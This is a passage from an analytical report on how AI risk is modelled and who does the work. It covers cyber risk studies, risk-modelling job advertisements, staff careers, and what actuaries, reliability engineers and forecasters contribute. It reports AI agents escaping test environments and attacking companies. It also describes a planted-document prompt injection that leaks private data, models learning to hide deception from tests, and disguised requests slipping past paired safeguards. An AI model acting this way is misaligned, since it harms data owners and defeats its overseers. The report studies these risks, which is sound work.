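Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The rationale in the language models' output was that AI tools might hinder the attackers. The models' ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the very expensive outcomes and lowered the average. At least part of the fall may therefore come from how the models' estimates represented uncertainty.

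Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could say where they disagree, and they think the results may help with comparisons, such as which defences to improve first. The simulation describes uncertainty about average annual damage, not the damage in an exceptionally bad year, which they think modellers should estimate separately.

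### Who supplied the work and the judgement

The report has 20 authors. Eight worked at SaferAI, and a ninth did the work there before moving to Pour Demain. The other 11 include people from companies such as Cisco and Irregular, universities and research centres such as Edinburgh and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, and policy organisations such as RAND. The title page lists employers but not professions, so we can't tell from it how many authors trained in machine learning or whether any is an actuary.

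The cybersecurity experts are also hard to count. Four refined the scenarios, one reviewed each baseline, nine took part in the Delphi study and one checked the machine-generated values. The report doesn't say whether any of them filled more than one role, so there could have been as few as nine experts or more than 20.

These experts may well have supplied less than half of the working hours. If "part-time" means half-time, the nine people in the Delphi study spent a combined total of at most about four and a half months on it. The modellers built nine scenarios, gathered the data and wrote the software, which probably took much longer.

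But the cybersecurity specialists supplied most of the human judgement. They helped to choose the scenarios, corrected the baselines, checked the difficulty ranking and made or reviewed the uplift estimates. An actuary or a reliability engineer could have done much of the other work. But cybersecurity isn't one of the four professions people usually name when they argue that risk modelling takes little away from alignment research, and a team drawn only from those four would still have needed cybersecurity specialists for most of the important numbers.

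### A model that relies more on forecasters

Halstead and Righetti (2026), who work at GovAI, a non-profit that researches how to govern AI, divided the work differently in a second cyber model. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* studies malicious software that spreads between computers by itself and destroys or locks data. Its main examples are two attacks from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which they think caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

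Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle for would-be attackers is developing an "elite exploit", code that can take over widely used software remotely without the victim doing anything. The US National Security Agency had developed such exploits, which leaked in April 2017, and both attacks used them within two months. Halstead and Righetti therefore asked how much the risk would rise if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months.

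Their model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members are able to launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. If the result for a class is *p*, the chance that it doesn't attack that year is 1 − *p*. Multiplying the five values of 1 − *p* gives the chance of no attack, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one. The expected damage is that chance multiplied by the damage an attack would do.

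Suppose that *p* is 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 5% for the five classes (these probabilities are invented), and that an attack would cause $10 billion of damage. The chance of at least one attack is then about 14%, and the expected damage is $1.4 billion. If AI raised *p* for the second class from 2% to 30% and changed nothing else, the chance would rise to about 39% and the expected damage to $3.9 billion, an increase of about $2.5 billion.

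To estimate the real probabilities, Halstead and Righetti combined their own analysis with a survey they ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In the first wave, in mid-2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts took part, though two of the experts answered only a shorter version. The second wave, around the end of the year, again had 13 superforecasters but only four experts. Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage figure themselves because they thought it depended more on economics than on cybersecurity.

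They concluded that this kind of AI help would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. They regard these figures as a guide only to the order of magnitude. They had recruited whichever experts were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report, and the participants had no chance to discuss their answers. The survey also took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits than earlier ones. They now consider the survey's dates for this level of AI help conservative. The median expert had expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029.

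In the second wave of this survey, forecasters outnumbered specialists by more than three to one, so specialists don't always have to supply most of the estimates. The typical expert, the typical superforecaster and the authors broadly agreed on the size of the risk, although people in both groups disagreed a lot about how willing states would be to attack.

That agreement could mean that good forecasters can do much of the estimating once someone has explained the technical background. But all the participants had read the same 16-page briefing, which may have led them to similar answers, and there is no known outcome to check those answers against. Writing the briefing also required a good understanding of exploits. More than 20 outside people helped with review, discussion or comments before the report came out.

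Halstead and Righetti kept their risk model simple because simple models often forecast at least as well as complicated ones when data are scarce. A simple model also takes less of each expert's time than one that needs 50 estimates in each round. But defenders learn less from it about which stages of an attack AI makes easier.

### How scarce the specialists are

Risk modelling needs cybersecurity specialists, but that alone does not mean alignment research gives up much for it. Most people who defend company networks would never have become alignment researchers, so someone making the argument could add them to its list of professions.

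Estimating uplift takes someone who understands both attacks and AI. Murray and colleagues give the shortage of such people as one reason they ran the Delphi study for only one scenario. In the methodology paper, they expect the shortage to be worse for biological risks, because biology is further from AI than cybersecurity is.

The two reports show some signs of how small this pool is. Omer Nevo of Irregular co-wrote SaferAI's report, and GovAI's report thanks him for his help. Halstead co-wrote GovAI's report and is among the advisers and reviewers thanked in SaferAI's. This overlap could also just reflect professional networks, since researchers who know each other often ask each other for comments.

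In the illustrative table of costs, a year of a dual-skilled worker's time takes 0.24 researcher-years from alignment research. Nine experts working half-time for a month add up to 0.375 person-years, which would take about 0.09 researcher-years from alignment. Doing the same for all nine scenarios would take about 0.8, slightly less than employing one ordinary machine-learning researcher on risk modelling for a year. These figures depend on invented values, but they suggest that the scarcity of such experts may do more to limit risk modelling than to harm alignment research. Only nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part.

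That estimate applies to cyber attacks, where AI adds to a danger that people already understand. Murray and colleagues point out that a model of loss of control has no baseline without AI. It therefore has no equivalent of the security specialist who can review past attacks without knowing much about machine learning.

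## Who is hired to model AI risk

If people from other professions can do risk modelling, employers should be willing to hire them for it. Six recent vacancies give some idea of whether they are:

- The AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, with a deadline of 8 March 2026, is for a new UK government team that will model how AI agents could cause harm, including through loss of control.
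- Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* is for someone to lead a team working on the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google's policy on severe risks from its own models.
- Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026) is for someone to find new routes to harm and develop ways to measure the risk.
- SaferAI's *Research Scientist* is for someone to model chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from AI, under a contract with the European Commission.
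- CARMA's *Senior Technical Specialist* is for someone to trace how AI could cause catastrophes and to check the quality of the team's research. CARMA, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is a non-profit.
- OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* is for someone to model all the severe risks that the company prepares for, from biological attacks to loss of control.

SaferAI has also advertised for someone to lead its research on cyber, CBRN and loss-of-control risks. The table below omits this post because *Risk Modeling Lead*, a machine-written job-board summary, lists duties but no requirements or salary.

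| Post | Required background | Required AI experience | Preferred skills | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, agent risk modelling | Structured risk analysis in any field; published research or substantial written analysis | Deep knowledge of the alignment literature, or of cybersecurity and how AI agents will affect it | Hands-on work with language models; familiarity with evaluations | £65,000–145,000 |
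| Google DeepMind, FSF lead | Doctorate in economics, philosophy or a STEM subject, or equivalent experience | Three years of research in frontier AI safety or governance | Reasoning about uncertain research or forecasting problems; explaining technical topics to policy experts | $207,000–300,000, plus bonus and equity |
| Google DeepMind, risk assessment engineer | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience; Python | Five years with deep learning or large models; experience with advanced AI risks in production systems | Doctorate in computer science or machine learning; publications in the field | $174,000–253,000, plus bonus and equity |
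| SaferAI, CBRN risk | Significant research background in AI, CBRN or both | None specified for candidates with a CBRN background | Risk modelling; advanced statistics; work with specialists | $65,000–90,000 |
| CARMA, risk assessment | Several risk modelling methods; modelling how risks spread through society | Five or more years in AI safety, alignment or governance | Complex systems or control theory; work in AI safety or a related risk field | $140,000–220,000 |
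| OpenAI, threat modeller | Deep experience of threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking | Strong grasp of the alignment literature; knowledge of how evaluations work | None listed separately | $325,000, plus equity |

### What employers insist on

Most of these employers are fairly flexible about where candidates learned to analyse risk, but much stricter about what they know of AI. A reliability engineer with a doctorate would meet Google DeepMind's first requirement for the FSF post but probably not the second. To meet both in 2026, the engineer would have had to start research on AI safety or governance by about 2023. CARMA asks for five years, which would mean starting by about 2021, although it will consider less senior people who can show the same depth of expertise.

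This is a problem for the premise that outsiders can do the work, since the employers seem to want people who already have experience in the field. It is less of a problem for the second premise, that the people who do risk modelling would otherwise have contributed little to alignment research. Google DeepMind counts experience of threat modelling and safety frameworks towards the three years it asks for, and CARMA counts experience in governance. Someone who has spent several years on AI policy could take either job without alignment research losing anyone, except perhaps if they were about to retrain as an alignment researcher.

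The AI Security Institute's post is more surprising. Hands-on work with language models is an advantage but not a requirement, even though the team will model cases such as deceptive alignment in a system that a developer is using internally, which seems like a job for machine-learning researchers. A national security analyst who knew the literature on deception and power-seeking could qualify, as could a cybersecurity specialist with a good understanding of AI agents. The institute also plans to draw on the government's own national security experts, who are unlikely to be considering careers in alignment. But people often learn the alignment literature because they want to work in the field, so some strong candidates for this post would probably be useful to an alignment team too.

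SaferAI requires the least background in AI. Applicants can be biological weapons specialists who haven't studied AI or AI researchers who know no biology. Experience in risk modelling is optional. However, SaferAI describes its ideal candidate as someone who has done research on AI models and, preferably, CBRN risk assessment, so a machine-learning researcher may have an advantage over a weapons specialist.

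The Google DeepMind engineering post takes the most from alignment research. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, another version of the advertisement, advertises for two engineers with extensive research experience in deep learning or large models. It puts a general ability to assess future risks ahead of specialist knowledge of any one danger, but candidates must also be able to run machine-learning experiments. The engineers would join the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on subjects such as interpretability and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check). Someone good enough to get this job could plausibly do alignment research on the same team.

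With the invented values used earlier, two ordinary machine-learning researchers would together take 1.8 researcher-years from alignment for each year in these posts. A dual-skilled worker leading the FSF research would take 0.24 a year. The comparison somewhat overstates how much alignment work is lost to risk modelling, because the two researchers would spend part of their time building evaluations and other measurements.

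These requirements describe what employers would like, and they may settle for less. The AI Security Institute describes its list as examples of relevant expertise and doesn't expect one applicant to have all of it. SaferAI encourages people to apply even if they lack some of the listed skills, and gives promising candidates a paid test and a three-day paid trial. An actuary who did well in the trial might get the job despite an unpromising CV. A company that would accept a governance researcher might instead hire a machine-learning researcher who sent a better application.

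Six advertisements are also a small sample, and two come from one company. Even SaferAI, where risk modelling is one of four areas of work, often hires for other roles. When BlueDot Impact held *Inside SaferAI*, an online event about SaferAI's work, SaferAI was recruiting a standards researcher, a governance researcher, a research engineer and a policy associate.

### Actuaries and reliability engineers in the advertisements

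None of the six advertisements mentions actuaries or reliability engineers. Google DeepMind is slightly more open to policy analysts and forecasters, since it accepts research on AI governance and prefers candidates who have reasoned well about forecasting or other uncertain problems. OpenAI gives security, national security and safety as examples of relevant experience, so a safety engineer could argue that their experience counts. CARMA's preferred skills include control theory (the mathematics of keeping a system within set limits) and Bayesian methods of risk analysis, which some engineers would have.

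The omission doesn't prove that employers would turn these people away. CARMA has employed a former reliability engineer to help develop its risk assessment methods, yet its advertisement doesn't mention the profession. Employers may describe the skills they want and leave applicants to judge whether they have them. But an actuary who searched job boards for "actuary" would find none of these posts, so the outsiders who apply are likely to already follow AI safety, which raises the diversion share.

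The actuary would find jobs that use AI in insurance. Weekday AI's *Risk & Actuarial AI Expert* (2026), a contract post with an unnamed client, combines actuarial science with data science to improve decisions about insurance and other risks. It pays $100 to $120 an hour for 20 hours a week, which over a full year would be $104,000 to $125,000, more than SaferAI offers for a full-time job. The difference is smaller after contractors cover their own holidays and insurance, but many actuaries would probably still have to accept lower pay to join SaferAI.

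### What the pay suggests

Google DeepMind offers its risk assessment engineer the same pay as a research scientist who would build and test ways of detecting and stopping misaligned AI agents (*Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind*). Both posts list a range of $174,000 to $253,000 and a 15% bonus target. One would expect similar pay if risk modellers and alignment researchers came from the same labour market, so this fits the other evidence that the two jobs suit the same people. However, large companies usually set pay by grade, and both posts may just be in the same one.

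OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. The threat modeller's $325,000 is in the lower part of the range for OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* ($295,000 to $445,000), a technical post concerned with preventing cyber misuse. But it is slightly above the top of the range for the *Frontier AI Risks Lead* ($178,200 to $320,000 plus equity), a post in the team that investigates abuse of OpenAI's products. OpenAI seems willing to pay a threat modeller roughly what it pays a technical researcher, even though the threat modeller advertisement doesn't ask for machine-learning experience.

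The AI Security Institute's salaries are more direct evidence of what the government thinks it is paying for. Each combines an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance". At the top level, these are £68,770 and £76,230. The allowance is 45% to 55% of the total at every level, so the institute pays about twice the civil service salary to attract people who can model AI risk. However, it offers the same terms to its whole research unit, so the allowance doesn't show that risk modellers in particular are scarce.

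Comparing pay between employers is less useful. SaferAI and CARMA are both non-profits that model AI risk, but SaferAI's maximum salary is $90,000 and CARMA's minimum is $140,000. CARMA wants a more experienced person, and SaferAI would prefer to hire in France or the UK, where salaries are generally lower than in the United States. Non-profits can also pay well. According to METR's *Careers*, the non-profit, which publishes its own risk assessments, offers base salaries that compete with those of the top AI companies.

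SaferAI's low salary for CBRN risk modellers probably reflects what it can afford rather than how easy they are to find, since its researchers expect specialists who know both AI and biology to be especially scarce.

Low salaries do reduce the money that risk modelling might take from alignment research. Ten people on SaferAI's pay would cost $650,000 to $900,000 a year, less than half the $2 million assumed in the earlier example. But alignment researchers at non-profits can also cost less than that example assumed. The salary range for FAR AI's *Research Scientist*, for example, an alignment post, is $80,000 to $175,000. If a funder would otherwise have spent a quarter of the risk-modelling budget on alignment, that money would have paid for roughly one to three such researchers, ignoring overheads. The loss to alignment research might therefore be no smaller than in the earlier example.

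### The careers of people already in post

The people who do this work have more varied backgrounds than the job advertisements suggest. Malcolm Murray, lead author on SaferAI's cyber risk report and its companion methodology paper, is the best example of an outsider. According to GovAI's *Malcolm Murray*, he has a master's degree in business and economics and an MBA, used to hold the CFA qualification for investment professionals, and qualified as a superforecaster in 2014. According to The Org's *Malcolm Murray*, he worked from 2015 to 2023 at Gartner, a business research company, where he led research on risk and audit. He then spent a year as a research affiliate at GovAI before becoming SaferAI's head of research in September 2024.

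Murray's work on AI risk probably takes almost nothing away from alignment research. He appears never to have worked in machine learning, and if he had not moved to AI risk, he would most likely have kept advising companies about other risks. He is also both a forecaster and a risk specialist, so he is close to an ideal case for the argument and may not be typical.

Chloé Touzet, who led the paper whose definition of risk modelling this report uses, came from policy research. According to RUSI's page *Chloe Touzet*, she has a doctorate in political economy and spent five years at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, before becoming SaferAI's head of policy. So people from outside machine learning led all three of SaferAI's main papers on risk modelling.

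They had technical colleagues, though. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI and is an author of the cyber report, worked on large language models for about two years, according to Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*. Alejandro Tlaie, another author, developed tools at SaferAI for quantifying cyber risks. Tech Policy Press' *Alejandro Tlaie* credits him with a doctorate, two postdoctoral positions and ten years of interdisciplinary research that connects technical AI safety with policy. Tlaie may be someone who could have done alignment research instead of risk modelling. These four are fewer than half of the nine authors who worked on the cyber report at SaferAI, so their backgrounds can't show how much of its modelling depended on machine-learning expertise.

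CARMA published short staff biographies in about 2024. Besides its founder, who works across all its projects, five people led, worked on or contributed to its risk assessment programme. Anna Katariina Wisakanto led it. Joe Rogero, who helped part-time, was a former reliability engineer who had used event trees and analysed how equipment fails. Of the other three, one had studied philosophy, one psychology and one international security.

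Wisakanto led the research behind CARMA's adaptation to AI of probabilistic risk assessment, a method used in nuclear engineering. Her own background is in machine learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Anna Katariina Wisakanto*, she studied engineering physics, worked as a machine-learning engineer at the telecoms company Ericsson and later advised businesses on AI. At Ericsson she worked on problems such as predicting how phone users move around, which is not closely related to alignment, so it is unclear whether alignment research lost anything when she chose risk assessment.

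CARMA's founder, Richard Mallah, ran enterprise risk management systems at the asset manager BlackRock during the financial crisis and has worked in machine learning and AI for more than 20 years. CARMA's staff therefore came mostly from other fields, but two people near the top knew machine learning well. That resembles the mixed team in the earlier calculation, although neither Mallah nor Wisakanto would necessarily have become an alignment researcher.

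Rogero's career also shows that the advertisements are not a reliable guide to who gets hired. He might not have had the five years of experience that CARMA later wanted from a senior specialist, but it employed him part-time for his engineering skills. He had also taught an introductory AI safety course to more than 50 people and begun writing for MIRI. He is probably the engineer whose MIRI essay on frontier AI research was mentioned earlier. If so, the two examples of a reliability engineer moving into AI risk are the same person.

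Simon Mylius came to AI risk work from engineering. According to MIT FutureTech's *Simon Mylius*, he is a chartered engineer who led systems engineering teams for more than a decade. During a fellowship at GovAI in early 2025, he applied Systems Theoretic Process Analysis to frontier AI. Engineers use this method to identify accidents that can happen when the parts of a system interact badly, even if no part breaks. He now works on a database of AI incidents.

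While changing careers, Murray, Mylius and Rogero all spent time in AI safety or governance through an affiliation, a fellowship or teaching. Touzet seems to have moved straight from the OECD, though into a policy post. This suggests that experienced professionals can become useful in months or perhaps a year, rather than the three to five years that Google DeepMind and CARMA want. But the evidence is limited, because the biographies cover only people who made the move successfully, not the engineers and actuaries who applied and heard nothing back.

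Some outsiders contribute without changing careers. John McDermid is one of 20 advisers and reviewers whom Murray and colleagues thank in their methodology paper. He leads a centre for the safety of autonomous systems and has worked on the safety of computer-controlled systems for almost forty years, according to the University of York's *Our team*. SaferAI could draw on that experience without hiring him, so counts of vacancies or staff won't include people like him.

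## What actuaries, reliability engineers, forecasters and policy analysts can contribute

The biographies of people who model AI risk include those of a superforecaster, a reliability engineer and a policy researcher, but no actuary. They show that people can move into the field from those three professions, but not how much of their earlier training remains useful. A recruit who constantly needs help from a machine-learning colleague saves less time for alignment research than the staff list suggests. The four professions differ a lot in how much of this help their members need, and none can replace the cybersecurity specialists who supplied most of the judgement in SaferAI's model.

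### Actuaries

Actuaries estimate what insured events will cost. Their basic calculation is

Expected annual loss = frequency × severity.

Frequency is the number of claims a year, and severity is the average cost of a claim. For example, if a company's 1,000 delivery vans have had 250 claims in five years at an average cost of $8,000, the frequency is 50 a year and the expected annual loss is $400,000, or $400 per van. The insurer adds an amount for its expenses and for bad years, and charges the total as a premium.

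SaferAI's cyber model has the same structure. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the chance of success to get a frequency, and uses the damage per success as the severity. An actuary could therefore understand the model quickly. The difficulty is that actuaries normally get their frequencies from claims records.

How much this matters depends on the number of claims. If claims are independent, the typical error in an estimated frequency is about 1 ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of claims on record. The error is about 6% for the 250 van accidents, but it would be 50% for four. With no claims, an actuary can only set an upper limit. If 1,000 AI agents run for a year without a loss, the actuary can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 losses per 1,000 agents a year. That might be good enough to insure a chatbot that could misquote a price. But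 if the world goes three years without an AI catastrophe, the same calculation shows only that catastrophes probably happen less than once a year.

When a product has little loss data, actuaries use a standard method called credibility. They take a weighted average of the product's own loss rate and the rate for similar products, and give the product's own rate more weight as its data grows. If a new AI product has a loss rate of 10% in a small sample, similar software has a rate of 4%, and the product's own rate gets a weight of one tenth, the estimate is 4.6%. That estimate depends mostly on what the product is compared with. Deciding whether an AI agent behaves more like ordinary software, a careless employee or a hacker requires some understanding of AI agents.

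Insurers already face this problem. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct instructions. The incidents alarmed insurers but added nothing to the claims record, because nobody reported any damage. It is also unclear which policies would cover losses caused by an agent. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose private data. No conventional hacker would be involved, and the agent's initial access might have been authorised.

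Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL already insure AI against risks such as a model performing worse than expected, making up information or infringing copyright, according to Reuters. *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) reports that Munich Re's policy on model errors pays up to $50 million, while the largest AI companies may face liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. That estimate comes from insurers that specialise in AI risk, who have an interest in a high one, but $50 million would pay only 0.5% of even a $10 billion claim. The chief executive of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that nobody sells the billions of dollars of cover that these companies want.

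New firms keep entering the market. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (October 2026) reported the launch of Harbor, a San Francisco company that will help businesses with the risks of using AI agents.

Without claims records, insurers often run an AI system through simulations and count its errors, as the Hindustan Times article describes. An actuary can turn the error rate into a price, but someone else, probably from machine learning, has to design a test that produces errors like those customers will see. Armilla AI's *Applied Scientist, AI Risk* advertises such a job. Candidates need a master's degree or doctorate in computer science, machine learning, statistics or a related field, and research experience in AI. A background in AI safety or interpretability is "a significant asset". The scientist would study how models fail and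 would work with Armilla's underwriters and actuaries, who would use the findings to set prices.

So even an insurance company, where actuaries are easy to find, wants a machine-learning scientist to supply what they can't. Employing the actuaries takes almost nothing away from alignment research, but their work depends on that scientist, who might also have been a good alignment researcher and whose absence may be a large loss to the field.

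Claims records are also less useful when customers' losses are correlated. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* warns that companies in unrelated industries may rely on the same AI model, so one failure could produce thousands of claims. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If the claims all come from the failure of one shared model, it has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but a $50 million reserve would not cover the shared failure.

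Actuaries know well from hurricanes and earthquakes that many losses can arrive together, and this experience is probably the most useful thing they could bring to a risk-modelling team. Someone who has priced flood insurance will ask early on which losses could coincide. They will also be suspicious of an average that hides one year of enormous losses, a weakness Murray and colleagues acknowledged in their own results.

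Insurers can also learn something from how a customer uses AI, without studying the model. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, a September 2026 article on what insurers should learn from the attack on Hugging Face, suggests asking whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system, what stops the system from reaching data outside its task, and whether staff use AI tools the company hasn't approved. An actuary could eventually check whether the answers predict losses. This approach would help with ordinary commercial harm, but not with an AI system that deceives the accountable person.

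An actuary who wanted to model AI risk would first have to learn how to get estimates from experts instead of records, and how a new version of a model can make last year's record almost worthless. This seems manageable for someone who has already passed difficult actuarial exams. The supply of actuaries is also large compared with the need. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 30,000 actuary jobs in 2023 and projected 22% growth by 2033. If 50 actuaries left for AI risk modelling, insurers and pension funds would lose fewer than one in 500. But that growth also means actuaries have plenty of other offers, so a non-profit with low salaries may attract mainly those who already worry about AI.

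### Reliability engineers

Reliability engineers work out how often equipment will fail and what happens when it does. In a fault tree, they roughly add the probabilities of the smaller failures if any one would cause the main failure, and multiply them if all have to happen together.

Probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant combines fault trees with event trees like the one in the phishing example. An engineer might start with a loss of outside electricity, then ask whether the backup generators start and whether the cooling pumps keep running. A fault tree for each system breaks its failure down into possible causes, such as faulty valves, faulty switches and human errors, many of which have failure rates from years of maintenance records. The engineer multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds up the results for the paths that end in damage to the reactor core to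 get the expected frequency of core damage per year.

Records don't cover everything, so this also takes a lot of expert judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of severe accident risks covered five nuclear plants, and its formal expert panels had roughly 40 members. Reactors are much better understood than frontier AI models, and their design stays largely the same for decades. If an AI study used panels of the same size and half the members had to know frontier AI, it would need about 20 such people, more than twice the number of specialists who joined SaferAI's Delphi study. Such a study might therefore be hard to staff even if the outside experts were easy to find.

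Engineers from these industries are also used to asking whether safeguards fail together. Take two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that disables both. If *q* is the chance that one safeguard fails and β is the share of failures with a shared cause, then

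Chance that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If *q* is 1% and β is a tenth, both safeguards fail about 0.11% of the time, because the shared cause contributes 0.1% and separate failures add about 0.008%. That is about eleven times the rate for independent safeguards. A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would still disable all three 0.1% of the time.

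The result depends mostly on β, the share of failures that have a common cause. If β is 1%, both safeguards fail together about 0.02% of the time, and if it is 50%, they fail together about 0.5% of the time. In a power plant, common causes include a flood that reaches two pumps and a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on both. Engineers can use records to estimate how often these occur.

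An AI developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and use a second model to screen its answers. If the two models learned from similar data, a cleverly disguised request might get past both. Estimating how often this happens takes experiments on the models and some knowledge of how they learn. Attackers also search for weaknesses that the two models share and can tell one another when they find one, whereas most power plant accidents involve no adversary. A reliability engineer would know that β, the fraction of failures that the safeguards share, matters, and would stop a modeller from multiplying two 1% failure rates as if they were independent. But most of the evidence for the value of β would have to come from someone who knows AI.

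Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why they had to change the risk assessment method used in the nuclear industry. An engineer can divide a power network into generators, transformers and circuit breakers and combine their failure rates. Nobody can yet do this with a neural network, which has no equivalent parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep changing their models through further training, and a model may find ways to pursue a goal that its developers didn't expect. They write that, to a traditional assessor, this is like modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

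Their framework therefore begins with "aspects" of an AI system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and what it has access to, rather than with mechanical parts. Assessors trace paths forward from these aspects and backward from possible harms. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to its own store, and an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. When the system later retrieves the document to answer an ordinary question, it follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker.

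For each path, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, each typically spanning a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because AI has no records that could support an exact probability. The assessors also write down their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

Bands reflect uncertainty better than exact figures, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If a path has three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of the whole path is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator might ignore a risk at the lower end of that band but ban a product over a risk at the higher end. Someone has to narrow the bands, which again takes knowledge of AI, at least for the steps inside the AI system.

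The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI has a similar view of the gap. Oil and gas engineers usually have years of data and detailed causal models, whereas AI developers have benchmarks. The engineer thinks traditional methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI, but finds some of the ideas useful. The engineer is probably Joe Rogero, who co-wrote the framework paper, so the agreement between the two works is fairly weak evidence.

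One of these ideas is the difference between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. AI developers can test whether a model will deceive them, and might then train it until it passes. The engineer fears that this teaches the model to hide its deception from the test, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. In a fault tree, the test would then look like a better safeguard than before, though it had become a worse one. The analogy explains the danger but not how likely it is, so alignment researchers would have to measure how often such training makes models hide their deception.

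Systems safety engineers study a machine together with the people, software and rules around it. Touzet and colleagues apply a method from this field, the one Simon Mylius used, to the release of an AI model. In their hypothetical example, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the human who could overrule it reacts too late. An engineer can find this weakness by studying who controls what, and how quickly, without examining the model's internals.

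Systems safety engineers who work on drones or self-driving vehicles also have practice with a problem that resembles alignment. A machine won't act on assumptions they leave out of its requirements, so they keep asking how it could follow an instruction literally and still do something dangerous. Alignment researchers call this behaviour specification gaming. The two groups don't always learn from each other, because some safety engineers assume their methods will work on AI unchanged, and some AI researchers see that those methods won't and dismiss the whole profession.

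Reliability engineers first need to learn how training shapes a model's behaviour and which of their usual data have no equivalent in AI. Those who learn this best may also become useful to alignment teams, which would raise their diversion share. But most of the work on human oversight, shutdown procedures and release decisions needs much less of this knowledge, and it seems the safest place to use engineers who would never have done alignment research.

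### Forecasters

Good forecasters are well calibrated, which means that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% for something that happens scores 0.01, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters can use regular scores to see when they are overconfident, and other people can use them to decide whom to listen to.

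Combining forecasts also helps. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts predicted events related to threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 questions with known answers, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, a large gain for very little work. However, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that continued the current trend.

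Averaging forecasts removes errors only when forecasters make different ones, and most of them underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. One of these results was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Scored by the method above, those two Olympiad forecasts would get about 0.95 and 0.84, both far worse than a guess of 50%.

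In the same tournament, both superforecasters and experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The two groups had almost the same accuracy across all the questions. They underestimated progress specifically in AI, and the experts did so by less. This counts against the idea that a good general forecaster needs no knowledge of the subject.

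The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a regular panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. Two of its 2026 reports suggest that the problem continued.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | Experts: 14% | 33%, by GPT-5.2, soon after the survey |
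| Longest software task that an AI system can complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, in hours of human work | April–May 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The programming result is less bad than it looks, because the test was so small that solving a few more problems can look like several years of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, so progress forecast to take five years took a few weeks. A reader commented that the test had just 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three, whereas GPT-5.2 solved five.

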